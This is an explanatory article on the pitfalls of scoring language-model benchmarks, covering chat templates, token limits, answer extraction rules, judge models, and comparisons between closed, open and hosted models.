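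Chat models are harder to score than the base models in OLMES because a chat template wraps the prompt in markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply. Verma tested how the template interacts with the scoring method by giving Qwen3-14B the same 1,000 MMLU questions in four set-ups.

| Set-up for Qwen3-14B | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|
| Chat template, written answer, no examples | 77.2% |
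| Chat template, written answer, five examples | 75.2% |
| Plain prompt, most probable letter, five examples | 75.8% |
| Chat template, most probable letter at the start of the reply | 21.1% |

Three of the set-ups scored within 2 points of each other, a difference small enough to be chance. The 21.1% score is no better than guessing, even though the model and the questions were the same.

The harness in that run relied on the first token of the reply being the answer letter, but the chat format did not always put it there. A chat model may begin with a word such as "The" or with a formatting marker. If the four letters together have only 1% of the probability, the harness is comparing tiny numbers that may have little relation to the answer the model would write.

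Verma repeated the comparison between written answers and letter scoring with a template on two other model families. The template lowered the score by 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B, compared with 56 for Qwen3-14B. Verma suggests several possible reasons for the differences, including how each template places the answer and how each model's tokenizer treats letters, but did not test them.

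This fault can reverse a ranking because the loss in accuracy varies so much between models. Mistral-7B scored 51.0% on MMLU in another of Verma's experiments, about 26 points below Qwen3-14B's best result. With letter scoring behind a template, Mistral-7B would still have scored about 49% and beaten Qwen3-14B by almost 30 points.

A missing space can cause a similar fault. Many tokenizers encode "A" at the start of a line and "A" after a space as different tokens. If the prompt lists the options with one token and the harness scores the other, the model has to connect the two. OLMES puts a space before each option letter so that the token in the list is the same as the token after "Answer:".

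Leaving out the chat template can also lower a score. In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) gave models sequences of seven words or symbols that follow an abstract pattern and asked for the eighth. For example, the answer to "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat" is "risk". Each prompt included three solved sequences, and the multiple-choice version listed four possible answers. The model got the point only if the right word or symbol was the most probable token in its whole vocabulary.

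| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, multiple choice | Plain prompt | Chat template |
|---|---|---|
| English words | 84.5% | 91.0% |
| Symbols | 33.5% | 80.5% |

These gains can't be carried over to MMLU, because the task is different and its answers are words or symbols instead of letters. But a plain prompt made a capable model appear barely able to do the symbol task. Pinier and colleagues used plain prompts for their main comparison of 17 models and warn that a low score there doesn't prove a lack of ability. In that comparison, Llama-3.2-3B scored 51.0% as a base model and 39.5% after instruction tuning. The missing template may account for some of the drop.

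Sending the same text to a base model and a chat model isn't enough to make the comparison fair, because the base model wasn't trained on the chat template's markers and the chat model may do badly without them. Testing the chat model with and without the template shows how much of the difference comes from the template.

Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the company scores MMLU. It presents five worked examples as earlier turns of a chat. Its harness takes the model's most probable token and removes any spaces. If the result is not A, B, C or D, the harness takes whichever of those four letters is most probable.

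This procedure almost always gives the same answer as comparing the four letters from the start, because a letter that is the most probable token overall is also the most probable of the four. The answers can differ when a letter has two tokens, one with a space and one without. The example turns are probably a more important protection than this procedure, since they show the model replying with a bare letter.

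For GPQA Diamond, Liquid AI uses the same way of reading answers with a chat template, but lists no worked examples. It asks each question ten times with the options in different orders and averages the results, so a preference for one letter can't help or hurt a model much. The 14 small models in its tables score between 21% and 35%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The scores may be this low because the questions are very hard. But the set-up resembles the one that failed for Qwen3-14B, and a run with written answers would show whether it is lowering the scores here too.

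Liquid AI also compares scores across two protocols. It reports that LFM2-1.2B scores 55.2% on MMLU in English and 46.7% on a version in other languages, keeping about 85% of its English performance. The English test used five examples and a chat template, while the other test used neither. The 8.5-point drop could therefore come from the languages, the missing examples, the missing template or some combination.

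A short trial can catch most of these faults before a full run. Verma recommends inspecting a small sample by hand whenever testing a new model family. The evaluator can print the most probable first tokens for a few dozen questions and add up the probabilities of the four answer letters. If the total is low, or if the most probable letter often differs from the letter in the model's full response, the harness should score the written responses instead.

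### Closed models that give no probabilities

Many closed services return only text. An evaluator who uses one can't compare the probabilities of the four letters, score full answer texts or use the cloze formulation, and so can't apply the better-of-two rule in OLMES either.

An evaluator can still score the letter the model writes, with little loss for capable models. LLaMA-65B's scores under the original MMLU code and HELM differed by only 0.1 points, and in Verma's tests of Qwen3-14B, some written-answer scores were higher than the letter-probability score and others were lower. The evaluator can also shuffle the options and average the scores over several orders, as Liquid AI does, because that needs only the model's replies.

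Some services return probabilities for only the few most probable tokens. The evaluator can compare the probabilities of the four answer letters if all of them are listed. If a letter is missing, its probability is below that of every listed token, which is often enough to rule it out.

Another option is to ask each question many times with random sampling and estimate each letter's probability from how often it appears. With 100 replies per question, the estimate for a letter with a true probability of 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points. Running all of MMLU this way would take 1.4 million replies. The method is impractical for cloze scores, because an answer text with a probability of 0.005 would appear only about once in 200 replies.

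If one model in a comparison gives no probabilities, the evaluator should score every model on the letter it writes. Hugging Face points out that comparing only the probabilities of the four letters helps weaker models by ruling out every other reply. Suppose 8% of an open-weight model's replies contain no letter. Scoring written answers would give no credit for those questions, while comparing letter probabilities would add about 2 percentage points to the model's score even if it ranked the letters at random. Using probabilities for the open-weight model alone would therefore give it an advantage over a closed model that doesn't provide them.

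This solution doesn't work for older base models that can't use answer letters. Falcon-7B would score near 27% on ARC-Challenge in a comparison with a closed model, although its cloze score of 49.7% shows that this understates its knowledge. The cloze score isn't comparable with the closed model's written-letter score either, because the two come from different tasks. The evaluator can report both of Falcon-7B's scores and explain that only the lower one comes from the same task as the closed model's.

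## Extracting and checking written answers

To score a written answer, the harness must determine whether the model finished, where the final answer is, what form it takes and whether it matches the answer key. A mistake at any of these steps can make the harness mark a correct answer wrong, and some models lose far more points this way than others.

### Did the model finish?

Every test run limits how many tokens a model may write. If the model reaches the limit while still working through a question, the response stops, usually without a final answer. Verma measured the effect by running Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 test questions in the published version of GSM8K and changing only the token limit.

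| Limit, in tokens | Responses cut off | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 0.08% |
| 64 | 100% | 2.27% |
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.85% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

With 8 tokens, the model got one question right. With 1,024 it scored 93.18%, using the same weights, prompts and scoring rule.

If a high share of responses are cut off, a low score may reflect only the token limit. Once the share is near zero, the cause must lie elsewhere, such as in the prompt, the extraction rule or the model itself. The share doesn't equal the points lost, though. At 256 tokens, only 40.8% of responses finished but accuracy was 51.55%, so at least a tenth of all responses were cut off but still marked correct, presumably because the answer came before the cut.

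A token limit that suits one model can be too low for another. Qwen3-8B's responses averaged about 290 tokens in the test above. With its reasoning mode on and a limit of 256, it used every token on reasoning and scored 8.4%. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar loss at a higher limit. When the limit for Qwen3-4B fell from about 8,000 tokens to 2,048, its average score on four reasoning tests fell from 62.4% to 31.9%, and 93.3% of responses hit the limit.

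Even a limit of 32,768 tokens may be too low for hard problems. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), that limit cut off less than 1% of responses on MATH-500, but on AIME problems it cut off 7% to 11% from four reasoning models and 0.3% to 7% from four others. If cut-off responses count as wrong, a higher limit could add up to 11 points to one model's score and almost nothing to another's.

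Verma recommends raising the token limit on a separate set of questions until few responses are cut off and accuracy stops rising. A high limit adds little to the average response length when most responses end on their own. Raising the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens lengthened Qwen3-8B's average GSM8K response by only 3 tokens.

A model can also leave a response unfinished by ending it too early. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) describes a fine-tuned version of Olmo-3-7B that left its reasoning unfinished in 55.1% of GSM8K responses but reached the limit in only 0.4%. A higher limit would not have helped, so the harness should record why each response ended.

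Switching off a model's reasoning also reduces cut-offs, but it changes what the test measures. In *Same question, different history* (2026), GLM-5.1 completed about 23% of its answers under a fixed limit, and about 95% with reasoning off. Switching it off was suitable for an experiment about how models describe history, but would not be for a comparison of reasoning ability.

An evaluator may also keep a tight limit on response length to compare models at the same cost. Cut-off responses are then a legitimate part of the result, provided the evaluator reports the limit with the scores.

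### Finding the answer in the text

Verma also saved one set of Qwen3-8B's GSM8K responses and scored it with three extraction rules:

- *Last number:* take the last number in the response. Accuracy was 90.37%.
- *Strict marker:* take the number after "####", the marker that GSM8K's own solutions use. Accuracy was 87.87%.
- *Loose patterns:* look for phrases such as "answer is" or for a result after an equals sign, and otherwise take the last number. Accuracy was 54.59%.

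The responses were identical, so the gap of almost 36 points comes entirely from the rules. Three invented responses to the cafeteria problem, whose answer is 9, show how each rule can fail. Suppose the loose rule takes the first number after an equals sign.

| Response | Strict marker | Last number | Loose patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 − 20 = 3. 3 + 6 = 9. #### 9 | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| 23 − 20 = 3. 3 + 6 = 9. There are 9 apples left. | None | 9 | 3 |
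| 23 − 20 = 3. 3 + 6 = 9. #### 9. There were 23 at the start. | 9 | 23 | 3 |

The strict rule misses correct answers that lack the marker, and the loose rule picks up intermediate results. The last-number rule worked best on Qwen3-8B's responses, but it would work badly for a model that often adds a closing remark.

Harnesses usually implement such rules as regular expressions, which are text patterns that a program searches for. How often the patterns fail depends heavily on the model. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, the patterns found no answer in 47.4% of responses from a Llama 3 model with 3 billion weights, but in only 3.3% from a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion. Comparing the two models' accuracy under these patterns would mostly measure how they phrase their answers.

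A faulty extraction rule can also distort a comparison between zero-shot and few-shot prompts. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) describes a rule that failed on 19.5% of zero-shot responses and 76% of five-shot responses. For Llama 3.3 70B with five examples, the rule lowered F1, a measure of classification accuracy from 0 to 1, by about 0.53, while adding the examples actually lowered it by about 0.27.

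Examples in the prompt can also make answers easier to extract. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) tested eight models with 1 to 8 billion weights on MMLU-Redux, a corrected sample of 5,700 MMLU questions. They scored the responses with regular expressions and with xFinder, a language model built to extract answers (*xFinder*, 2024).

| Prompt | Accuracy, regular expressions | No answer found by them | Accuracy, xFinder |
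|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, free format | 57.8% | 5.5% | 59.7% |
| Zero-shot, reasoning requested | 57.6% | 8.2% | 60.3% |
| Zero-shot, fixed answer format | 57.7% | 0.6% | 58.0% |
| Five worked examples | 60.3% | 0.8% | 60.7% |

Five examples appear to add 2.5 points to the free-format zero-shot score when answers are extracted with regular expressions, but only 1.0 with xFinder, so more than half of the apparent benefit came from answers that were easier to find. On the science and mathematics subjects, the few-shot prompt scored 0.5 points higher with regular expressions, while the zero-shot prompt scored 0.7 points higher with xFinder.

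The measured effect of reasoning also depends on how answers are extracted. Asking for reasoning was no better than requiring a fixed format when regular expressions extracted the answers, but it was 2.3 points better when xFinder did. A fixed format makes scoring more reliable, but it can also keep a model from working through the problem.

### Comparing the answer with the key

After the harness extracts an answer, it has to recognise different ways of writing it. This is a serious problem in mathematics, where 1/2, 0.5 and 2/4 are equal.

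Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) shows how much the checking program can matter. The leaderboard used the 1,324 hardest MATH problems, with five worked examples in the prompt. Models had to end their answers with "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." The program made errors in extracting the answer, converting it into a mathematical expression and comparing it with the key.

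| Step | What the model wrote | What the old program did |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | "So it's 1/9" | Found no answer, because the set sentence was missing |
| Conversion | 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0, in the set sentence | Kept only the 0 |
| Conversion | (−∞, −14) ∪ (−3, ∞) | Failed to read the intervals |
| Comparison | 0.333333, where the key was 1/3 | Treated them as different |
| Comparison | k = 1, where the key was 1 | Treated them as different |

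Hugging Face replaced the program with Math-Verify, which accepts more answer formats and checks whether two expressions are mathematically equal. It then rescored all 3,751 submitted models. The average model gained 61 problems, or 4.66 points. Scores for the Qwen models more than doubled. Scores for the DeepSeek models almost tripled, because these models usually put the final answer in a box, which the old program couldn't extract. The top 20 in mathematics changed completely, and many models rose by 200 places or more on the overall leaderboard.

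*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) separates finding the answer in a response from comparing it with the reference answer. The prompt instructed Qwen3 models to end with a line starting "Answer:", but they had been trained to put the answer in a box. Three scoring programs graded the same MATH-500 responses.

| Scoring program | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the "Answer:" line, compares the text | 18.55% | 35.05% |
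| Also reads boxed answers, compares the text | 78.15% | 71.73% |
| Math-Verify | 96.35% | 94.53% |

Reading the answer from the box added 60 points to the smaller model's score. Replacing the text comparison with Math-Verify added another 18 points for the smaller model and 23 for the larger one, because text comparison had rejected answers such as 2√2 where the key was √8. The choice of program also changed which model scored higher. The larger model led by 16.5 points under the first program, but trailed by 6.4 under the second and by 1.8 under Math-Verify.

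The choice of scoring program can affect whether a training method appears to work. After Qwen3-8B was trained to shorten its reasoning, its score rose by 66 points under the first program and fell by 3 under Math-Verify. The model began writing simpler answers, often only on the "Answer:" line, where Math-Verify missed some words and letters. A version that read both places recovered 3.2 points for the trained model, so the training had hardly changed its accuracy.

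Math-Verify is a good default for mathematics, but it makes mistakes. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found that it could fail on unusual formatting and on problems with several answers. It also works less well for other subjects. *General-Reasoner* (2025) took 50,000 answers that the model Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct and found that a checker based on Math-Verify accepted only 22.2% of them. The checker did worst on lists and phrases. Some of Gemini's judgments may have been wrong, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

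A checker can also accept answers it should reject. Symbolic comparison treats (x − 1)² and x² − 2x + 1 as equal, which is usually right. But if the task is to factor x² − 2x + 1, a model could earn the point by copying that expression from the question. Likewise, 0.333333 is a reasonable answer to some questions but is wrong when an exact value is required.

### Whether following the format should count

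The leaderboard's maintainers had earlier defended the strict format. In *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*, the user SandInTheDunes asked why the instruction-tuned model did so much worse in mathematics than its base version. The maintainers replied that it gave good answers but did not follow the format in the worked examples, and that the penalty was deliberate. People often want a model to copy a format from examples, for instance when it writes data for another program. The maintainers added that the penalty exposes models that have become too tied to one format.

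SandInTheDunes answered that users care about a good answer even if the format is off. ChuckMcSneed raised the same issue in *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct*. The maintainers replied that the test measured mathematics and the ability to learn from examples together, and that they were considering looser rules to focus on "true mathematical capabilities".

Copying a format is a useful skill, as the maintainers said, but a score that combines it with mathematical ability can't show which of the two a model lacks. The DeepSeek scores almost tripled when the rule changed, even though the responses were the same, so the old scores had mostly reflected whether the models followed the format. Evaluators who care about both skills can report accuracy under a tolerant rule and, separately, the share of responses in the required format.

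A strict rule for extracting answers is harder to defend in a zero-shot test than in a few-shot test, because no example shows the model the format. Unless the instruction states the format, the rule penalises the model for failing to guess it. Applying the same strict rule to both tests therefore doesn't treat them equally.

### Unreadable answers

Some responses have no answer that the harness can read. Let u be the share of such responses, a the accuracy on the rest and k the number of options. The evaluator can treat unreadable responses in three ways, each with its own formula for the score:

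- *Count them as wrong:* (1 − u)a
- *Replace each with a random guess:* (1 − u)a + u/k
- *Exclude them:* a

If 20% of a model's responses on a four-option test are unreadable and 70% of its readable answers are right, its score depends on how the unreadable responses are handled. The score is 56% if they count as wrong, 61% if they get the 25% credit expected from random guessing, and 70% if they are excluded.

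*MMLU-Pro* (2024) uses two patterns to search for an answer and picks a random option if both fail. *ABCD* (Nowak, Cadet and Chin, 2026) describes a random choice as the standard fallback for multiple-choice tests. Its own method picks the option closest in meaning to the last sentence of the response, so the choice is based on what the model wrote.

The method of scoring unreadable responses makes little difference when there are few of them. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) compared excluding these responses with replacing them with random guesses, and each of the 15 models' scores changed by less than half a point. Only 9 of the 240 test runs had more than 5% unreadable responses.

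With many unreadable responses, the choice can reverse a ranking, as two models' scores on one task in *Cognition-Oriented Emotion Tracing from Causes to Consequences in Real-World Social Scenes* (2026) show:

| Model | Readable responses | Score, unreadable as zero | Score, unreadable excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| AffectGPT | 17% | 4.64 | 27.38 |
| Emotion-LLaMA | 61% | 5.22 | 8.61 |

Excluding unreadable responses also means that the two models are scored on different sets of questions, and the questions left for each model may be the easy ones. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026), GPT-5 ran out of tokens on 3% to 25% of its binary addition problems. Excluding the cut-off responses would have raised its accuracy on medium-sized problems by up to 0.58 on a normalized scale.

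*Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) excludes unreadable responses on the grounds that they reflect real faults in the model, such as contradictory answers or endless repetition. Such faults are a better reason to count the responses as wrong than to exclude them. Excluding them had little effect there, since only 1.3% of the checked responses were unreadable.

When extraction fails on an answer that a person could read, the evaluator should fix the extraction rule. If a person couldn't read it either, the model hasn't answered, and the response should count as wrong. *ScopeBench* (2026) comes close to this policy. It parses failed responses again with more tolerant patterns, sends the prompt once more to models with many failures, and keeps any responses that are still unreadable in the total. Of its 21 models, 17 had no unreadable responses. The other four included Claude Opus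 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so even strong models can give unreadable responses.

### A second model as extractor or judge

An evaluator can also have a second language model read each response, either as an extractor, which only finds the answer, or as a judge, which also decides whether the answer is correct.

Molfese and colleagues had people label the intended answer in 1,000 responses and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and is 100 for perfect agreement. Kappa between the human labelers was 97.0. When the tested models had written out their reasoning, kappa with the human labels was 89.7 for the larger version of xFinder and 84.3 for regular expressions.

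xFinder's mistakes can add points that a model has not earned. Molfese and colleagues gave it responses that committed to no option, for which the right output is "no valid answer". With one kind of response to ARC-Challenge questions, the larger xFinder named a letter 67.6% of the time, and 82.3% of those letters were correct. The extractor had answered the question itself. Reading every case where an extractor and a simple pattern disagree would help to catch this.

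A judge that has the answer key can be reliable when answers are short. *EvalMem* (2026) found that GPT-5 mini agreed with human labels on 96.7% of answers, and that changing the judge moved average scores by at most 0.6 points and did not change the ranking. In *HyperBrowseComp* (2026), three other judges regraded 3,384 short answers, and accuracy changed by at most 0.8 points.

A judge can agree with people on most answers and still be biased. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge given the official answers agreed with people on 88.3% of legal answers. It wrongly rejected 10.8% of all answers and wrongly accepted only 0.9%, so it put accuracy at 62.1%, while people put it at 72.0%. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends reporting both error rates for this reason.

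Model judges are less consistent when there is no answer key. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two OpenAI models to choose between the same pairs of responses 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict, and a stable majority took 11 repeats. Yagubyan chose pairs whose responses were similar in quality, so verdicts should vary less when one response is clearly better.

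Rewording the judge's instructions can also change its verdicts. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested 25 judges. After subtracting the disagreement that appears when the same prompt runs twice, they found that rewording lowered agreement by 5.7 points when the judges decided whether a statement was true, and by 18.1 points when they rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. A judge model may make the tested model's score less sensitive to rewording, but the score then also depends somewhat on how the judge's instructions are worded.

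Newer judges still score inconsistently. *RAR^2* (2026) reports that when GPT-6 Astra graded the same professional answers four times against a list of criteria, the total score changed for 24% of them. Averages over many answers vary less. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), rerunning a judge moved a model's overall result by 0.5 to 1.2 points, while switching to another judge moved it by up to 4 points.

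A different judge can also change every score without changing the ranking. In *Benchmark Factory* (2026), a judge from another model family scored coding agents about 11.5 points higher but ranked them identically. Simpler automatic measures can have a similar fault. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) compared text-matching scores with marks from the human jury of a linguistics olympiad. The rankings agreed, but the automatic scores were about 13 points too high for weak systems. Scores from different judges are therefore not comparable, even if both judges rank models well.

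### A checking routine

An evaluator can catch most of these errors before publishing:

1. Save every full response and the reason it ended. Rescoring saved text is cheap, and it makes the effect of a new rule easy to measure.
2. Count the cut-off responses for each model. If any model has more than a few, raise the limit for all of them and run the test again.
3. Use one extractor and one checker for every model. They should accept every format that the models commonly use, such as a box and an "Answer:" line. If a judge model does the marking, fix its version and instructions as well.
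4. Draw a random sample of responses from each model, perhaps 200, and have someone mark them without knowing which model wrote them. If the program makes errors on 2% of a model's responses, a sample of 200 measures that rate with a standard error of about 1 point.
5. Read the unreadable responses separately, because a random sample may contain few of them.
6. If the rules need fixing, rescore every model, then check the new rules on a fresh sample.
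7. Publish each model's share of cut-off and unreadable responses and its rates of wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers.

The error rates matter most when they differ between models. If the program wrongly rejects 3% of each model's answers, the gap between their scores barely changes. If it wrongly rejects 1% of one model's answers and 6% of the other's, it gives the first model a 5-point advantage.

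## Running closed, open and older models on equal terms

Even after fixing the questions, prompt and scoring rules, an evaluator may be able to test some models directly but have only published scores for others. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it, but the maker of a closed model decides which version to run and can withdraw it at any time.

### Copying scores or rerunning models

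Published scores from different sources often come from different protocols, but copying them avoids running the model and may be the only option if the model has been withdrawn. Gu and colleagues collected ARC-Challenge scores from six sources and added their own under OLMES, which takes the higher of a model's scores in the cloze and lettered formats.

| Source | Worked examples | Format | Falcon-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
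|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 25 | Cloze | 47.9% | 60.0% | 59.4% | 60.2% |
| Llama 2 paper | 0 | Cloze | 42.4% | – | 49.4% | – |
| Mistral 7B paper | 0 | Probably cloze | – | 55.5% | 48.8% | – |
| Falcon paper | 0 | Cloze | 44.5% | 54.9% | 49.4% | – |
| OLMo paper | 0 | Cloze | 47.5% | – | – | – |
| Llama 3 model card | 25 | Letters | – | – | 67.6% | 78.6% |
| OLMES | 5 | Better of the two | 49.7% | 78.6% | 67.3% | 79.3% |

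Mistral-7B's published scores range from 54.9% to 60.0%, and it reached 78.6% when it could answer by letter. It leads Llama 2 13B by 0.6 to 11.3 points in all four sources that list both models. But someone who took Mistral-7B's score from the Falcon paper and Llama 2 13B's from the leaderboard would put Llama 2 13B ahead by 4.5 points.

Gu and colleagues conclude that a new model can be compared with scores copied from earlier work only if that work described its whole set-up and the new test uses the same one. The Mistral paper does not meet this condition, because its format and its correction for answer length are unclear.

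Rerunning every model avoids this problem, but the evaluator may set up an unfamiliar model badly. The Mistral paper reports 43.2% for Llama 2 7B, while Meta's paper reports 45.9%. Published scores are therefore still useful for checking a rerun.

If the maker has withdrawn a model, the evaluator can rebuild the protocol used to test it and run the new model under that protocol. To check the reconstruction, the evaluator needs an anchor, a third model that is still available and has a published score under the original protocol.

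Suppose a 2023 paper gives a withdrawn model 62% and an open-weight model 58%. If the open-weight model scores 58.4% under the rebuilt protocol, the protocol is probably close to the original, and a new model's 71% can be compared with the withdrawn model's 62%. If the open-weight model scores 64%, something in the set-up is different. Adding 6 points to the withdrawn model's score would not correct for the difference, since the same change might have moved that model by 2 points or by 12. Rerunning several models with different scores would show how much the effect varies.

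### What a closed model hides

Evaluators access a closed model through its maker's programming interface (API), which accepts a prompt and returns a reply. They see little of what happens in between.

| Hidden or changeable | Why it matters | What the evaluator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Some scoring methods need them | Score written answers for every model |
| Instructions added by the maker | One model gets help or restrictions that another lacks | Use the API, and give every model the same instructions |
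| Exact version | One name can refer to different models over time | Request a dated version and record the name |
| Updates and withdrawal | Nobody can repeat the test later | Save every reply, and run all the models in the same period |
| Routing, tools and processing of replies | Other software may contribute to the answer | Turn tools off, and keep the data returned with each reply |

A model's name shows how much control the maker gives users over which version they run. The name "gpt-5.4-2026-03-05" includes a date and should keep referring to one version, but "gpt-5.3-chat-latest" can refer to a new version after any update.

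Hidden instructions are usually a system prompt, which is text the model receives before the user's question that tells it how to behave. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government website where the public compares models. The site at first ran open-weight models without a system prompt, while closed models typically came with their makers' default instructions. This may have put the open-weight models at a disadvantage. One of them, Chocolatine, needed its own system prompt to perform comparably. The site's operators also couldn't tell whether a closed service's reply came from the language model alone.

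Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, recommend treating results from hosted services as tied to a date and repeating important tests. They also ask providers to send each reply with a fingerprint, a code that changes whenever the system behind the service changes. Without one, an evaluator can ask the same small set of questions at the start and end of a long test. A clear change in the score suggests the model was updated in between, although a small set will miss small changes.

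### How researchers tested ChatGPT in 2023

Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024), in *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, reviewed research on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to early October 2023. They identified 255 papers and found 212 relevant, 70 of them peer-reviewed and 142 preprints.

| Practice | Preprints | Peer-reviewed papers |
|---|---|---|
| No comparison with an open model or another method | 71 | 30 |
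| Comparison on different samples of questions | 54 | 34 |
| Model version reported | 33 | 29 |

Of the 111 papers that compared models, 88 scored them on different samples. Typically, researchers tested ChatGPT on a random sample of a benchmark and compared its score with other models' scores on the full benchmark. Many used only 10 to 50 questions for ChatGPT.

A random sample doesn't favour any model on average, but a small one gives a very uncertain score. With 50 questions and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 7 points. Testing the other models on the same 50 questions would at least have ensured that no model got an easier set.

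Of the 212 papers, 192 gave their prompts and 113 provided code, but only 62 (29%) reported which version of the model they had tested. Even with the prompt and code, nobody can repeat a test without knowing the model version.

Balloccu and colleagues also counted the test items that researchers had exposed to OpenAI. The company's policy allowed it to train on conversations from the ChatGPT website, but not on data sent through the API after March 1, 2023. Researchers had used the website for 90 papers, exposing about 4.7 million items from 263 datasets. For more than half of those datasets, they exposed over 95% of the items in the part they used.

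The 4.7 million figure is an estimate. When a paper didn't mention taking a sample, Balloccu and colleagues assumed that its researchers had entered the whole dataset, which may overstate the exposure. They could not count unpublished tests, which understates it. OpenAI might have trained on the items, though exposure doesn't prove that it did. A competitor whose model nobody had tested through a website would not have had the same opportunity.

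They make six recommendations:

- Read the provider's data policy, and use a form of access that keeps test items out of training.
- Interpret closed models' scores cautiously, because their training data is unknown.
- Use open models where possible.
- If cost forces the use of a sample, test every model on that sample, and rerun the other models instead of copying their best published scores.
- Publish the prompts and how they were developed, the model version, the dates of the test and the sampled data.
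- Report any test items that were exposed.

Testing only open models doesn't help someone decide whether a closed model is worth paying for. The most useful recommendation for comparisons is to test every model on the same sample. This costs little because the sample is already small enough to run on the closed model.

### The API and the chat product

Most published scores for closed models come from an API, but most people use these models through a chat website or app. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the two give the same results. Between March and May 2026, the researchers sent identical prompts through both routes to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

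The questions came from nine benchmarks. Six were general tests such as MMLU and GSM8K. Wang and colleagues cut these six from 28,659 questions to 858 that distinguish especially well between models. The other three measured social bias, factual reliability and sycophancy, the tendency to take the user's side.

To isolate the effect of the interface, they took these precautions:

- They asked every question five times by each route, in a new chat each time, with memory and personalisation switched off.
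- They sent each question by both routes within seconds, so that an update could not separate the two.
- They switched off tools such as web search. Gemini's web search could not be switched off, so they instructed the model not to use it.
- They extracted and graded all the answers with the same program, which agreed with human checkers on 98.7% of the 1,280 items they reviewed.

All seven systems scored higher through the API, by 1.9 to 4.6 points and by 3.4 points on average. Some gaps on single tests were much larger. GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 19 points higher through the API on WinoGrande, a fill-in-the-blank test, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did 28.4 points better on the sycophancy test.

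The route also changed some rankings:

| Test and system | API | Chat product |
|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.4% | 88.3% |
| WinoGrande, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87.3% | 89.0% |
| BBQ (social bias), GPT 5.4 Thinking | 92.8% | 90.8% |
| BBQ (social bias), GPT 5.3 Instant | 91.5% | 93.9% |

The API and chat rankings agreed well when the systems' scores were far apart but poorly when they were close. On the factual test, where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.96. On MMLU, where all the systems scored between about 92% and 96%, it was 0.11.

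Wang and colleagues then tried to reproduce the chat results through the API. For five systems, they added system prompts that other people had published as the products' hidden instructions. This made repeated answers vary about as much as they did in the chat products, but the average size of the accuracy gap only fell from 6.5 to 6.4 points. (These averages are larger than 3.4 because they use the size of each gap, regardless of which route scored higher.) Changing the randomness settings made no significant difference to accuracy, and changing the reasoning setting mattered in only one of the cases they tried.

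The cause is still unknown. The published system prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, and a company may run a different version of its model in its chat product. Wang and colleagues tested only one subscription level per company. The size of the gap may also depend on their questions, since questions that separate models well are probably more sensitive to small changes than a full benchmark.

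An evaluator comparing a closed model with an open-weight one should test the closed model through its API, because the chat product adds software that the open-weight model lacks. Scores from the chat product better reflect what subscribers get. A table that mixes API scores for some models with chat product scores for others is not a sound comparison of either the models or the products.

### The same open weights can give different scores

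Many evaluators lack the hardware to run a large open-weight model, so they pay a hosting company to run it for them. Epoch AI tested several such models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts, with everything else kept constant, and found that scores depended on the host for every model. It found several causes:

- Some hosts returned errors because of limits on how many requests they would accept.
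- Some returned empty replies, or cut replies off before the token limit.
- Some allowed fewer tokens than they advertised. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B needs more than 32,000 tokens for this test, and some hosts don't allow that many.
- A request to Amazon's service, sent through the routing service OpenRouter, lost its reasoning setting, so gpt-oss-120B did equally well at low, medium and high.

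Epoch AI counted an answer as wrong if the host still returned an error after up to three retries. This is a reasonable way to rate hosts, but it mixes the host's reliability with the model's ability. For its public benchmark results, Epoch AI normally resolves such errors before it reports a score. It also found that hosts were noticeably worse at running the recent GLM-4.6 than the established Qwen3, so a comparison made in a model's first weeks may underrate the model.

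*Token Arena* (2026) found that scores across 19 services running gpt-oss-120B varied by 4.8 points on a combination of tests and by 9.5 points on AIME 2025. That exam has only 30 problems, so chance could explain part of the larger figure. But Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, describes an earlier test that averaged 32 runs of the exam on each host and also found surprising differences.

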